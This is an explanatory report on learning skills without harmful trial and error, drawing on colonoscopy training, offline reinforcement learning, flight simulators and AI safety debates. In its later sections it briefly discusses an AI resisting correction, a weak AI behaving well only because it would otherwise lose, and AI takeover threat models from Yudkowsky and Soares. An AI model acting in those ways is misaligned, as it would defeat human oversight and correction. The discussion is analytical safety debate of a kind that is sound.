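# Can competence be acquired without harmful real-world trial and error?

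## What it means to learn without harmful mistakes

In trial and error, a person or machine learns by trying an action, observing the result, and adjusting. This works well where mistakes do little harm. In surgery, flying, driving, and work on live computer systems, some mistakes injure people or destroy irreplaceable things, so teachers and engineers have looked for other ways for learners to practice, such as simulators, records of what others did, and supervisors ready to take the controls. How much skill these substitutes can produce is a practical question for medical schools and airlines, and now for people who build robots and software agents.

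A doctor's first colonoscopy is a small example of the problem. The doctor feeds a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to the cecum, the pouch at its far end, then draws it back while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tube may loop or stick at a bend, and occasionally it perforates the bowel wall. In population studies cited in *Inflammatory Bowel Disease Is not Linked to a Higher Rate of Adverse Events in Colonoscopy*, this happened in 0.03% to 0.11% of procedures.

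Hospitals supervise doctors who are learning to perform colonoscopies. In *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, Ding, Wang and Lin (2026) reviewed the first 1,769 colonoscopies that eight doctors performed at a Beijing hospital. A supervisor was present throughout and took over the insertion 282 times when it proved too difficult. Early on, trainees who worked mostly with awake patients reached the cecum unaided in 63% of cases, compared with 77% for those who worked mostly with sedated patients. Both groups ended at about 95%.

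The Beijing doctors made plenty of mistakes, but with a supervisor in the room, a mistake such as a stalled tube usually causes a delay of a few minutes. This report is concerned with learning without *harmful* mistakes, which is therefore a much weaker requirement than learning without any mistakes. The doctors were also in live training, which means practice on the real thing, where errors have real effects. Whether they could have done some or all of that learning elsewhere is a separate question.

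### What a real mistake supplies

A real mistake shows the learner how the world responds. A trainee can learn about pushing too hard from resistance at a bend or a groan from an awake patient. Mistakes also put pressure on the learner, who has a reputation and an income to lose. If they pile up, the learner can lose the job.

All of these were at work among New York's heart surgeons. From 1989 the state collected death rates for coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and published them by hospital and by surgeon. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, found that the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reports that 20% of the worst-performing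 quarter of surgeons stopped doing the operation, against 5% of the rest. Of 18 departed surgeons who answered a survey, 10 denied that the report card had influenced them. Bypass results in New York improved significantly faster than the national average just after the scheme began, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*.

The surgeons may have learned from their results, but they may equally have taken more care because others were watching. Removing weaker surgeons also raises a group's average without anyone in it getting better. We can't tell from a better average which of these happened. The difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to learn without real mistakes, because a simulator that supplies the same information may supply little of the pressure.

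Real harm does not always give the learner information. Sey, Cocco and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Trainee Participation in Colonoscopy Procedures With Quality Metrics*, compared 5,951 Ontario colonoscopies that involved a trainee with 29,548 that did not. After adjustment, doctors were 21% less likely to find a sessile serrated polyp, a flat growth that is hard to see, when a trainee took part. A trainee who misses one does not find out at the time, and so lacks what is called consequential feedback, or information from real outcomes that matter to someone. Live training provides some of this feedback, but it is late and inconsistent.

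### Policy, reward and a robot on a staircase

Machine learning has exact words for trial and error. Imagine a delivery robot that carries parcels down a staircase. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation: on a dry step with a light parcel, say, walk fast. Its *reward* is a number that scores the result. Suppose its designers award 10 points for a fast delivery, 8 for a slow one, and minus 1,000 for a fall. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by rewarding the results of the robot's own actions. In the usual notation, the aim is to find the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

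J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over possible random outcomes, and γ is a number, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

If walking fast ends in a fall one time in a hundred, a fast descent scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 on average, while a slow descent scores 8, so slow is better. But the robot does not start with the one-in-a-hundred figure. It has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. The direct way to find out how often fast walking ends in a fall is to walk fast until it falls.

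Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count this dependence on live interaction among the biggest obstacles to wider use of RL, since collecting experience can be expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or health care. They describe an alternative called *offline RL*, in which the algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record of situations, actions and results collected beforehand, and the policy acts in the world only after training has ended. Our robot might learn from a year of logs made by robots under human remote control, without taking any trial steps of its own.

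### Four ways to avoid the harm

The most familiar way to learn without harmful mistakes is to practice in a simulation. A robot can fall down a simulated staircase a million times, and a surgical trainee can repeatedly perforate a virtual bowel, without causing any harm. But where the simulation differs from reality, what they learn may be wrong.

Learning from records can still depend on harm that happened earlier. If a robot learns from logs that contain falls, some robot has already fallen. Logs without falls may contain very little about what causes a fall.

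The learner can also act for real under a supervisor who can take over, as at the Beijing hospital. The same idea applies quite directly to machines. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch a program learn Atari video games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to imitate the human's decisions, so that the human could eventually stop watching. The scheme blocked every catastrophe of a simple kind, but they calculated that harder settings would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

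More recent robot systems also learn from the operator's takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that stores the operator's corrections as training examples, and another that treats the start of a takeover as a penalty. Most such systems still rely on a person to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* uses a learned agent to make that decision and keeps the human as a backup.

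Supervision limits what the learner gets to practice. The Beijing supervisors took over at the difficult bends, so the trainees lost practice on the part of the insertion they could not yet do.

Finally, one can allow real-world trials but limit them to those where any harm is recoverable. The robot may try a new stride on the bottom step, where a fall means a scratch, but not at the top. Trials must exclude irreversible errors, after which no later action can restore what was lost, so someone has to know which actions could cause them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines how a learner can find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. One answer is to assume that the learner knows the limits in advance. Another is to give it a safe action it can always take when unsure, which for the robot could be standing still and calling for help.

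### Fidelity and transfer

Skill gained in a copy or from a record is useful only if it carries over to the real task, which is called transfer. The Beijing trainees had all qualified in gastroscopy, the camera examination of the stomach, before they used a colonoscope. Ding and colleagues suggest this is one reason the trainees needed fewer cases than other studies report. That is a reasonable guess, but the study had no group of trainees without gastroscopy training for comparison.

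Transfer can also be negative, meaning that practice in one setting worsens performance in another. If the simulated staircase is always dry, the robot may learn a long, quick stride that slips on wet stone. On a rainy day, it would then do worse than an untrained robot that moves slowly.

The simulator there lacked fidelity, which means a close match to the real task in the respects that matter for learning. Fidelity may have little to do with looks. For a walking robot, a staircase of plain grey blocks with the right friction has higher fidelity than a beautifully drawn one with the wrong friction.

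### Why helping and replacing are different claims

"Simulation helps" and "simulation can replace live training" answer different questions, although they sound like weak and strong versions of the same claim. A trial that settles one question may be useless for the other.

To test simulation as a supplement, a researcher gives two groups the same live training and adds simulator time for one of them. To test it as a replacement, the researcher has one group use the simulator instead of some or all of its live training. Both designs require testing everyone on the real task afterward. *Validation of a Tool-Based Visual Anorectal Examination Advanced Simulator* describes one trial of each kind, both in sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the colon. Sedlack and colleagues gave both groups the standard week with patients and gave one group three additional hours on a simulator.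 Gerson and Van Dam trained one group only on a simulator and the other only at the bedside. Even if the simulator group in Sedlack's trial clearly did better, that would not show whether simulation could replace the week with patients, or whether three more hours of any practice would have helped as much.

A third comparison, between simulator training and no training, is common and is the easiest test for a simulator to pass. In Cochrane's *Can virtual reality simulation training supplement and/or replace early patient-based training* (2025), Sabrie, Khan and colleagues reviewed 20 trials of virtual-reality training for endoscopy, the general name for such camera examinations. Ten trials compared the simulator with no training, and only five compared it with training on patients. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Simulator trainees completed procedures unaided about 1.6 times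 as often as untrained novices, but less than half as often as novices taught on patients. The evidence for the second figure is thin and comes from two trials.

Replacement claims can also rest on a statistical mistake, which is to conclude that simulator training and live training are equally good because a trial found no significant difference between them. A small trial will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, give the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, in which the investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

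Gadour, Al Saeed and colleagues (2026) still make this mistake in *Virtual reality training for gastrointestinal endoscopy*. They conclude from "generally comparable" results in examinations of the upper gut that virtual reality is "at least as effective as conventional methods", but several of the comparisons behind this only found no significant difference. Their review also includes the Gerson and Van Dam trial, in which 72% of the trainees taught at the bedside completed the procedure unaided, against 29% of those taught on the simulator. They do, however, recommend simulators only as an addition to conventional training.

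A non-inferiority trial is a proper way to show that a substitute is good enough. As *Non-inferiority trials* explains, researchers decide in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. An equivalence trial also checks that the substitute is not better by more than the margin. *Demonstrating equivalence and non-inferiority of medical education concepts* (Klasen and Sopka, 2021) presents both designs as tools for comparing teaching methods. Suppose the margin in a non-inferiority trial is 5 percentage points of unaided completions. If the confidence interval for the simulator group runs from 14 points worse to 10 points better, the difference is not significant, but the trial has not shown that the simulator is good enough, because the loss could exceed 5 points. If the interval runs from 4 points worse to 1 point worse,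 the simulator group did significantly worse, but the simulator passes because the whole interval is within the margin.

Rare harms are even harder to rule out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that when a complication has not occurred in n cases, with n above 30, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. (If the risk per case is p, the chance of seeing no event in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n.) In the Cochrane review, the trials that compared simulators with patient-based training and tracked adverse events reported none in 72 procedures, which is compatible with a risk of about 4%, nearly forty times the top of the usual range for perforation. Even the much larger Ontario study recorded perforations in only 0.05% of the procedures with trainees, or about three cases, too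 few for Sey and colleagues to run an adjusted comparison.

### What counts as competent

All of this assumes that we know what competence means, and the word covers at least three standards. One is a safe first live performance, in which the trainee may be slow and need help but does no damage. Another is the performance of an average professional. The most demanding is expert performance in a rare emergency.

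The number of cases a learner needs depends heavily on the standard for competence and on the statistical test used to measure it. The Beijing trainees who worked mostly with sedated patients needed a median of 37 cases to reach the cecum unaided in 18 of their last 20 attempts, and 80 to do so in 19 of 20. Under a different statistical test of the same skill, the median was 107. These figures don't cover finding adenomas, which the trainees did not get better at with experience. The British training system requires 280 colonoscopies before a doctor may work independently and 1,000 for bowel cancer screening, according to *User, expert, and construct validation of a new colonoscopy simulator*.

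Simulators look most promising for the first of these standards. *Strategies and Educational Approaches to Colonoscopy Training* (2026) found the most robust gains among novices who had done fewer than 20 colonoscopies, and weaker gains among more experienced doctors. Rare emergencies may be an exception, because doctors seldom encounter them in live training. At the perforation rates given earlier, doctors who have done 280 colonoscopies will have encountered between 0.1 and 0.3 perforations on average, and most will have encountered none. The realistic alternative to simulator practice for such an emergency is usually no practice at all, so it is appropriate to compare simulator-trained doctors with untrained ones here, even though that comparison overstates the benefit of simulators elsewhere.

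## Four answers and where they disagree

People who train pilots, surgeons, robots and software disagree about how much skill a learner can gain without harmful mistakes. Some think practice in a good enough simulation is sufficient. Others think learners can gain the skill from records of earlier attempts. Many insist that nothing can replace real experience. A fourth group agrees that learners need real experience but thinks they can get it without serious harm.

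### A good enough copy

Aviation regulators accept that practice on a realistic copy can replace practice on the real thing. Under their rules, an experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new type of airliner entirely in a simulator, and may first land the real aircraft on a scheduled flight with passengers aboard and a training captain in the next seat. The reasoning is that pilots respond to the instruments, the view, the feel of the controls and the motion of the cabin. If a simulator reproduces all of these and reacts to the controls as the aircraft would, what a pilot learns in it should also work in the aircraft. Regulators check the likeness by comparing the simulator's responses with measurements from test flights. Test pilots take the risk of collecting those measurements once, and thousands of trainees can then make their mistakes on the ground.

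Some roboticists train robots in simulation and put them to work with no further training. They can't match the simulation closely to reality, because nobody has measured the friction of every staircase in a city, so they vary the simulation instead. The delivery robot might train on thousands of simulated staircases, some steep, some slippery, some with a parcel that shifts halfway down. A stride that suits only one staircase will score badly over the whole set, so training favors a stride that works on nearly all of them. That stride should also work on a real staircase if it falls within the simulated range.

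We can roughly quantify "good enough". Suppose that at each decision the simulation and the real staircase give different results with probability at most ε. Over T decisions, the chance that they diverge is at most T × ε. If they never diverge, the robot scores the same in both, so its average scores can differ by at most T × ε times the gap between the best and worst possible scores. If the robot makes 200 decisions on the way down and ε is one in 10,000, the chance of a divergence is at most 2%. The gap between a fast delivery (10 points) and a fall (minus 1,000) is 1,010 points, so the real average could be about 20 points below the simulated one, which is more than the reward for a delivery. This is the worst case, and most divergences would be harmless scuffs, but a simulation that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 may still not be good enough if its errors affect whether the robot falls.

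The weak point in the roboticists' argument is the phrase "within the range", because engineers can only vary the things they think of. If no simulated staircase ever had a dog asleep on it, practicing on a million of them may not prepare a robot for a staircase that does.

### Other people's mistakes

The argument for learning from records is that somebody has usually made the mistake already. A surgeon who has done 1,000 operations has probably never seen a complication that happens once in 5,000, but a registry of a million operations should contain about 200 cases of it.

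Levine and colleagues made this case for machines in their 2020 paper on offline RL. Programs that recognize images or process language improved enormously once researchers could train them on huge fixed datasets. Hospitals and car makers also hold large records of decisions and their outcomes, so an algorithm that could learn good decisions from those records would gain a lot of experience without putting anyone else at risk.

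Such a learner can do more than copy what it finds. Suppose that in the logs one robot hurried down the dry upper steps and then fell on the wet lower ones, while another crept down the whole staircase and arrived safely. A learner that knows the result of each stretch can combine the hurried top half with the careful bottom half to get a better descent than either robot managed, without any robot having to fall again.

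Problems arise when the learner considers an action that nobody in the records took. If no robot ever took the stairs two at a time, there is no way to tell from the logs whether that leads to a quick delivery or a fall. A learner in live training that overrates the action will try it and see the result. An offline learner may go on overrating it, and Levine and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of the field. Coverage is how well the records include the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. An engineer can keep the policy close to actions with good coverage, but that also limits how far it can improve on the people or robots that produced the records.

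### Nothing replaces the real thing

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they want more than competence, and they argue that human data cannot take a machine far beyond human ability, because new theorems and inventions are by definition not in that data. They add that the best human data is running out. An agent that learns from its own actions does not have this problem, because the data it generates improves as the agent does.

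Silver and Sutton also object to the usual way of scoring a machine's actions, in which an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen its results. A machine that learns from such judgments can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the results themselves. For a cake recipe, the grounded reward is whether the people who ate the cake found it tasty, not an expert's opinion of the recipe.

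Their historical argument is probably the most persuasive. A machine trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making predictions and testing them against the world. A learner with only the records of its own day would inherit the errors in them and have no way to find them.

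It is less clear that any of this requires *live* experience. Their main example is AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is trial and error, but failed proofs harm nobody, and neither do the mistakes of the game-playing programs they mention. So their best evidence supports learning from one's own mistakes, but it doesn't show that those mistakes need to have real consequences.

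Silver and Sutton see a limit to what simulators can teach. They describe games and other simulated tasks as closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and say that agents trained on them "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems, which have many goals that nobody can define exactly. They count AlphaProof among the newer methods that can solve open-ended problems, although it too trained where mistakes were harmless. The agents they expect to learn from the real world, such as a health assistant that would learn over months from a user's sleep and heart rate, were still proposals in 2025. They also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer chances to step in.

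Defenders of surgical apprenticeship make a more practical version of the argument. William Halsted, who led surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital from 1889, trained surgeons by giving them more and more responsibility for patients over several years, and many hospitals still do something similar. Defenders argue that patients vary in ways that no designer of simulators foresees. An old operation may have left scar tissue, or an artery may run in an unusual place. They also argue that much of a surgeon's skill is in deciding whether to operate, when to stop and when to call for help, and that a surgeon may only learn days later whether the decision was right. Finally, they argue that a trainee who will have to speak to the patient's family is attentive in a way that few people are with a plastic model.

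Better simulators would partly answer the argument from variety, since a designer can add complications such as scar tissue. The argument from responsibility is harder to answer with a better simulator, because no patient's health depends on what a trainee does in one, however realistic it is.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reasons in a similar way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Here the learner is the company, which is trying to learn how to make its products safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. On that assumption, it could only practice for the jump, treating current systems as more dangerous than they looked. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back its GPT-2 language model. It now expects a series of gradually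 more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It calls this iterative deployment.

The strongest reason for iterative deployment is that people are bad at predicting what will go wrong. After about two years of selling access to its language models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, closely monitored internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards, and then restored limited access.

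Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's post on safety but accused it of rewriting the history of how it came to this policy. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, which started with the smallest version, looks a lot like iterative deployment, so caution and learning from use were perhaps never such clear alternatives.

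### Real trials without serious harm

People can usually learn from a mistake before it does damage. A trainee endoscopist can feel resistance rise well before the bowel wall tears. A learner driver finds out about braking distances when the instructor presses the second brake pedal. Both have made a mistake on the real task and learned most of what it could teach them, but someone stopped it before it did harm. If serious harm generally develops from small errors like these, learners can make the small errors and avoid the harm.

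Engineers who run large websites release new software to a small share of users first, watch for trouble, and go back to the old version if they find any. Suppose a fault in the new version breaks one session in 1,000 on a site with a million sessions a day. Releasing it to everyone would break about 1,000 sessions on the first day, while starting with 1% of sessions would break about 10, which is probably enough for someone to notice.

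Trials like this depend on three protections: a supervisor who can step in, stakes that rise only after success at lower stakes, and some way to undo what went wrong. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have proposed a similar scheme called Bumpers for aligning AI systems, or making their goals match what people intend. The developers test a system for signs of misalignment, correct it, and repeat until they see none. They then release it but keep monitoring it, and return to an earlier stage if serious warning signs appear. If the same failures keep coming back, they change plans. The researchers expect the process to settle down after fairly few rounds.

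A system that no longer shows warning signs may still have problems that the tests don't detect. The same difficulty applies to the trainee and the website. Engineers can restore a deleted database from a backup, but they cannot recall customers' private data once it has leaked. Protection also gives the learner less practice, as it did at the Beijing hospital. The proposal therefore works only if there is some warning before harm occurs and someone can recognize it in time. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a learner will rarely do serious harm if it can ask a competent mentor for help, but someone must still provide that mentor.

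### When the first error may be the last trial

Scholars of organizations were arguing about this question well before modern AI. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had recently published an article claiming that taking no risks is the highest risk of all, and the accident didn't change his mind. Four days after it, on April 1, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), in which he said that "without error there is no learning". He argued that the first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and that people find the faults by using them. He thought a rule that allowed only trials with guaranteed results would have stopped the steam engine. Such a rule would also be extremely expensive to apply, because anyone who wants to prove that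 no harm will occur has to rule out one imagined disaster after another.

Wildavsky expanded this into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which distinguishes anticipation (foreseeing and preventing dangers) from resilience (learning to recover from harm once it has happened). According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's 1990 review of the book, Wildavsky preferred resilience except where people can both predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that this exception is narrow because preventing a harm requires knowing what kind of harm it is, how likely it is, and which remedy works without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, because money, knowledge and good organization help with almost any problem.

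The book also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks. For instance, a city's food gets better when badly run restaurants close. Wildavsky makes the related claim that backups divide risk. Short points out that this works only if a part and its backup fail independently, which they may not do in large, tightly connected systems. Independence also matters in the restaurant example, where the rule works because one restaurant's bankruptcy doesn't bankrupt the others.

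Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organizations for which this condition does not hold. They belonged to a Berkeley group that observed air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers, and in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) they asked how such organizations could perform so reliably. Most theories of organization assumed that people learn by trial and error. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes someone recalling how strange it therefore seemed that groups existed "in which the first error was the last trial". Members of the Berkeley group doubted that trial and error was the best way to manage such risks, because one bad enough accident could end a whole industry.

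The best of these organizations came close to running without serious error, despite complex equipment and constant time pressure. They had different lines of authority for normal work, busy periods and emergencies. They also drilled a great deal and learned from small errors and near misses instead of large errors. They could do this partly because their predecessors had learned from large errors. Carrier aviation killed many people in its early decades, and navies wrote many of their rules after accidents.

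Wildavsky's position was less extreme than his slogans. In his 1979 letter, he recommended guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. The remaining dispute is whether people can tell beforehand which errors an organization would not survive. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) argues that resilience may work less well than prevention against some threats that are both poorly understood and catastrophic, and gives AI as an example.

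Short instead objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and says little about who gets which. Errors can teach one person while injuring another. A trainee surgeon learns from mistakes that hurt patients, and when an AI company learns from a release, its users may be the ones harmed. Even if everyone will be safer in the end, that does not settle whether this is fair.

### No failed first attempt

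In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the problem of the last trial to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They divide time into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains that researchers have to do alignment work Before, and that this work then has to hold up After, in different conditions. They can run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems, but they cannot test their methods thoroughly in the conditions that matter, because a failure there would leave nobody to learn from it.

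The Viking 1 Mars lander, the first example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, shows how this can go wrong even for careful engineers. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. NASA's engineers had planned for trouble and could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help the battery, but it overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact. They could have corrected many other errors by radio, but this one cut off the radio link they needed to correct it. An AI that resists correction would present the same problem.

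Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where the top is. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far does not look like this. It also criticizes the book for describing accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaving out the many reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

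A good record is weaker evidence than it seems when failure is fatal. Suppose each rung of a ladder has a 1% chance of exploding. The chance of climbing 50 rungs safely is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, compared with 100% on a ladder with no explosive rungs. So 50 safe rungs favor the harmless ladder by only about 1.6 to 1, and anyone still climbing has a perfect record on either ladder. But the record of AI also includes many failures that people noticed and survived, which are at least some evidence that smaller failures would precede a large one.

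The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the most direct reply. In a passage that a commenter quotes under the *Irretrievability* post, he complains that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about what works. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, similarly argues that the case for there being only one chance assumes today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that work on it now is irrelevant. This assumption is easier to believe if AI improves itself in one explosive burst than if it improves gradually.

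A commenter on the non-review replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. People can observe and learn from failures at one stage of AI progress, but at a later stage failure kills the observers. However smooth the transition, lessons from the first stage still have to work in the second. The same question comes up in a discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to the Asterisk review. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

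Christiano is right that the two claims are different, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only a weaker claim than the second, that the earlier lessons will be insufficient. The disagreement is therefore about transfer, with today's AI as the simulator and superintelligence as the aircraft. Lessons from today's AI could mislead, since a weak AI might behave well only because it would lose if it didn't, and people who can check its work may be unable to follow the work of a much stronger one. Gradual progress helps because each system fairly closely resembles the next, but only if each new system reveals its faults while people can still correct them. Researchers can compare simulator-trained pilots with others, but nobody can run that comparison for superintelligence, so evidence about transfer will have to come from elsewhere.

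### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about whether skills practiced on copies of a task, such as simulators, transfer to the real one. The best evidence that they do would be learners who practiced only in a simulator and whose first live performance was no more than a preset margin worse than that of live-trained learners. For a robot, the equivalent is a policy that works about as well on a real staircase as in simulation, with no further training. Evidence against transfer would be learners whose simulator scores kept rising while their live performance stayed flat. The evidence would be stronger if simulator practice made their live performance worse.

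Recorded data could replace trial and error if a policy trained only on that data outperformed, in the real world, the people or machines that produced it. Only matching them would be a weaker result, but still valuable where ordinary competence is enough. The opposite finding would be that such policies fail wherever the data covers situations poorly, that more data of the same kind doesn't help, and that a little real-world practice quickly does.

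To show that live exploration can be safe, a study would have to find that learners became competent while serious harm stayed below a limit set beforehand. By the rule of 3/n, it takes about 3,000 trials without a serious injury to show that the risk is below one in 1,000. The supervisor's share of the work also has to shrink, since a learner who is safe only because someone else does the difficult parts has not learned them. Serious harms with no smaller errors beforehand would be strong evidence against the approach, because no supervisor could anticipate them.

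The hardest of these questions to test is which skills need real stakes, because real stakes nearly always come with better information. The same report gave New York's heart surgeons their death rates and exposed them to public pressure. A fair experiment would give two groups the same practice and feedback, make the results matter for only one, and later test both on the real task. If the group with something to lose did better, its members learned from the stakes themselves or at least tried harder because of them. If the groups did equally well, a simulator would need only to supply the missing information. Ethics committees will not approve that experiment with patients' lives as the stakes, so most of the evidence is indirect.

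## Pilots trained in simulators

Pilots have trained in simulators since before the Second World War, so if simulated practice can replace real practice in any field, aviation should provide evidence of it. Aviation researchers also have a standard measure of how much live training a simulator saves.

### Counting the hours saved

That measure is the *transfer effectiveness ratio*, the number of live hours saved per hour in the simulator:

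transfer effectiveness ratio = (live hours needed without the simulator − live hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

In 1971, Povenmire and Roscoe reported that student pilots who spent 11 hours in a ground trainer needed about 9 fewer hours in the air. An hour in the trainer therefore saved an average of about 0.82 hours, or 49 minutes, of flying. A negative figure would mean that the trainer had increased the flying time students needed, which is called negative transfer.

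The ratio is an average, and it usually falls as simulator time grows. Beginners first use a trainer to learn things that are much the same in an aircraft, such as where the instruments are and the order of procedures. Once they know these, further practice adds less, and their remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that appear only in the aircraft, like misjudging a landing in gusty wind. A ratio of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that 55 trainer hours could replace a whole 45-hour flying course.

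This also affects when a simulator is worth paying for. Callender shows in *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use* that, if an exercise takes equally long in each, a simulator saves money only when the ratio exceeds the simulator's hourly cost divided by the aircraft's. If the trainer costs $50 an hour and the aircraft $100, the ratio must exceed 0.5. At those prices, Povenmire and Roscoe's students would have spent $550 to save $900. But suppose the first 8 trainer hours saved 8 hours of flying and the last 3 saved only 1. Those last 3 hours would have cost $150 and saved $100, so the students should have stopped at 8. An airliner costs so much more per hour than a simulator that even a low ratio saves money.

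### Trials with real aircraft

The best-known summary of the early trials is a 1992 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) by Hays, Jacobs and colleagues. It covered 26 military experiments from 1957 to 1986, 19 on jets and 7 on helicopters, according to *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020). Jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft generally did better than those who trained only in aircraft. That is good evidence for adding simulators to aircraft training, but it doesn't show how much flying they could replace.

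Some of the 26 experiments used a quasi-transfer design, in which pilots take the final test in a simulator instead of an aircraft. This design is now the more common one. Neal and colleagues found 26 later studies of airplane pilots, published between 2004 and 2018, and only 10 tested them in a real aircraft. The quasi-transfer design is cheap and safe, but it can't detect a fault that the training and test simulators share.

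Rantanen and Talleur (2005) reviewed 19 studies, published between 1940 and 2005, of how simulator training transfers to flight. According to a summary of the review in *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006), simulators taught people to fly by looking outside about as well as they taught them to fly on instruments. A simulator with no outside view became less cost-effective after about ten hours. Gains leveled off after about 25 simulated missions in some of the military studies covered by another review, which looked at studies from 1986 to 1997.

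One US Army experiment came closer to testing whether simulator time can replace time in the aircraft. Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer (2000) replaced 7.8 hours of a beginners' helicopter course with nine hours in a fairly basic simulator. None of these students failed or fell behind. In a comparison of ten simulator-trained pilots with 21 others on eight maneuvers, each attempt in the simulator saved about half an attempt in the aircraft. However, the groups were so small that a modest rise in failures could easily have gone unnoticed.

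Macchiarella and colleagues replaced much more of the flying with simulator training. At Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, the registrar randomly divided 38 beginners between two private-pilot courses. Eighteen students did all their training flights in a Cessna 172. The other 20 did 60% of theirs in a simulator built around a real Cessna cockpit. It did not move, but it had a 220-degree view and controls with realistic resistance. These students had to perform each maneuver to the official standard in the simulator before they tried it in the air.

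The researchers counted attempts instead of hours, so their version of the ratio gives the attempts saved in the aircraft per attempt in the device. These are some of the averages:

| Task | Attempts in the aircraft, aircraft-only group | Attempts in the aircraft, device group | Transfer effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic pattern (circuit around the airport) | 11.7 | 4.0 | 2.19 |
| Normal or crosswind landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
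| Stall with engine power on | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| Landing on a short runway | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Recovery from an unusual attitude, on instruments | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Takeoff from a soft field | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.06 |

The ratio was positive for 33 of the 34 tasks, and for 18 of them the device group needed significantly fewer attempts in the aircraft. The one negative ratio, for diverting to another airport, was close to zero and not significant. Macchiarella and colleagues think the differences between tasks are partly due to the quality of the scenery. The designers had drawn the area around the home airport in detail, and skills practiced there, such as landing, transferred well. Away from the airport, the scenery looked realistic only from about 3,000 feet up, and transfer was weaker for exercises such as circling a point on the ground at 600 to 1,000 feet.

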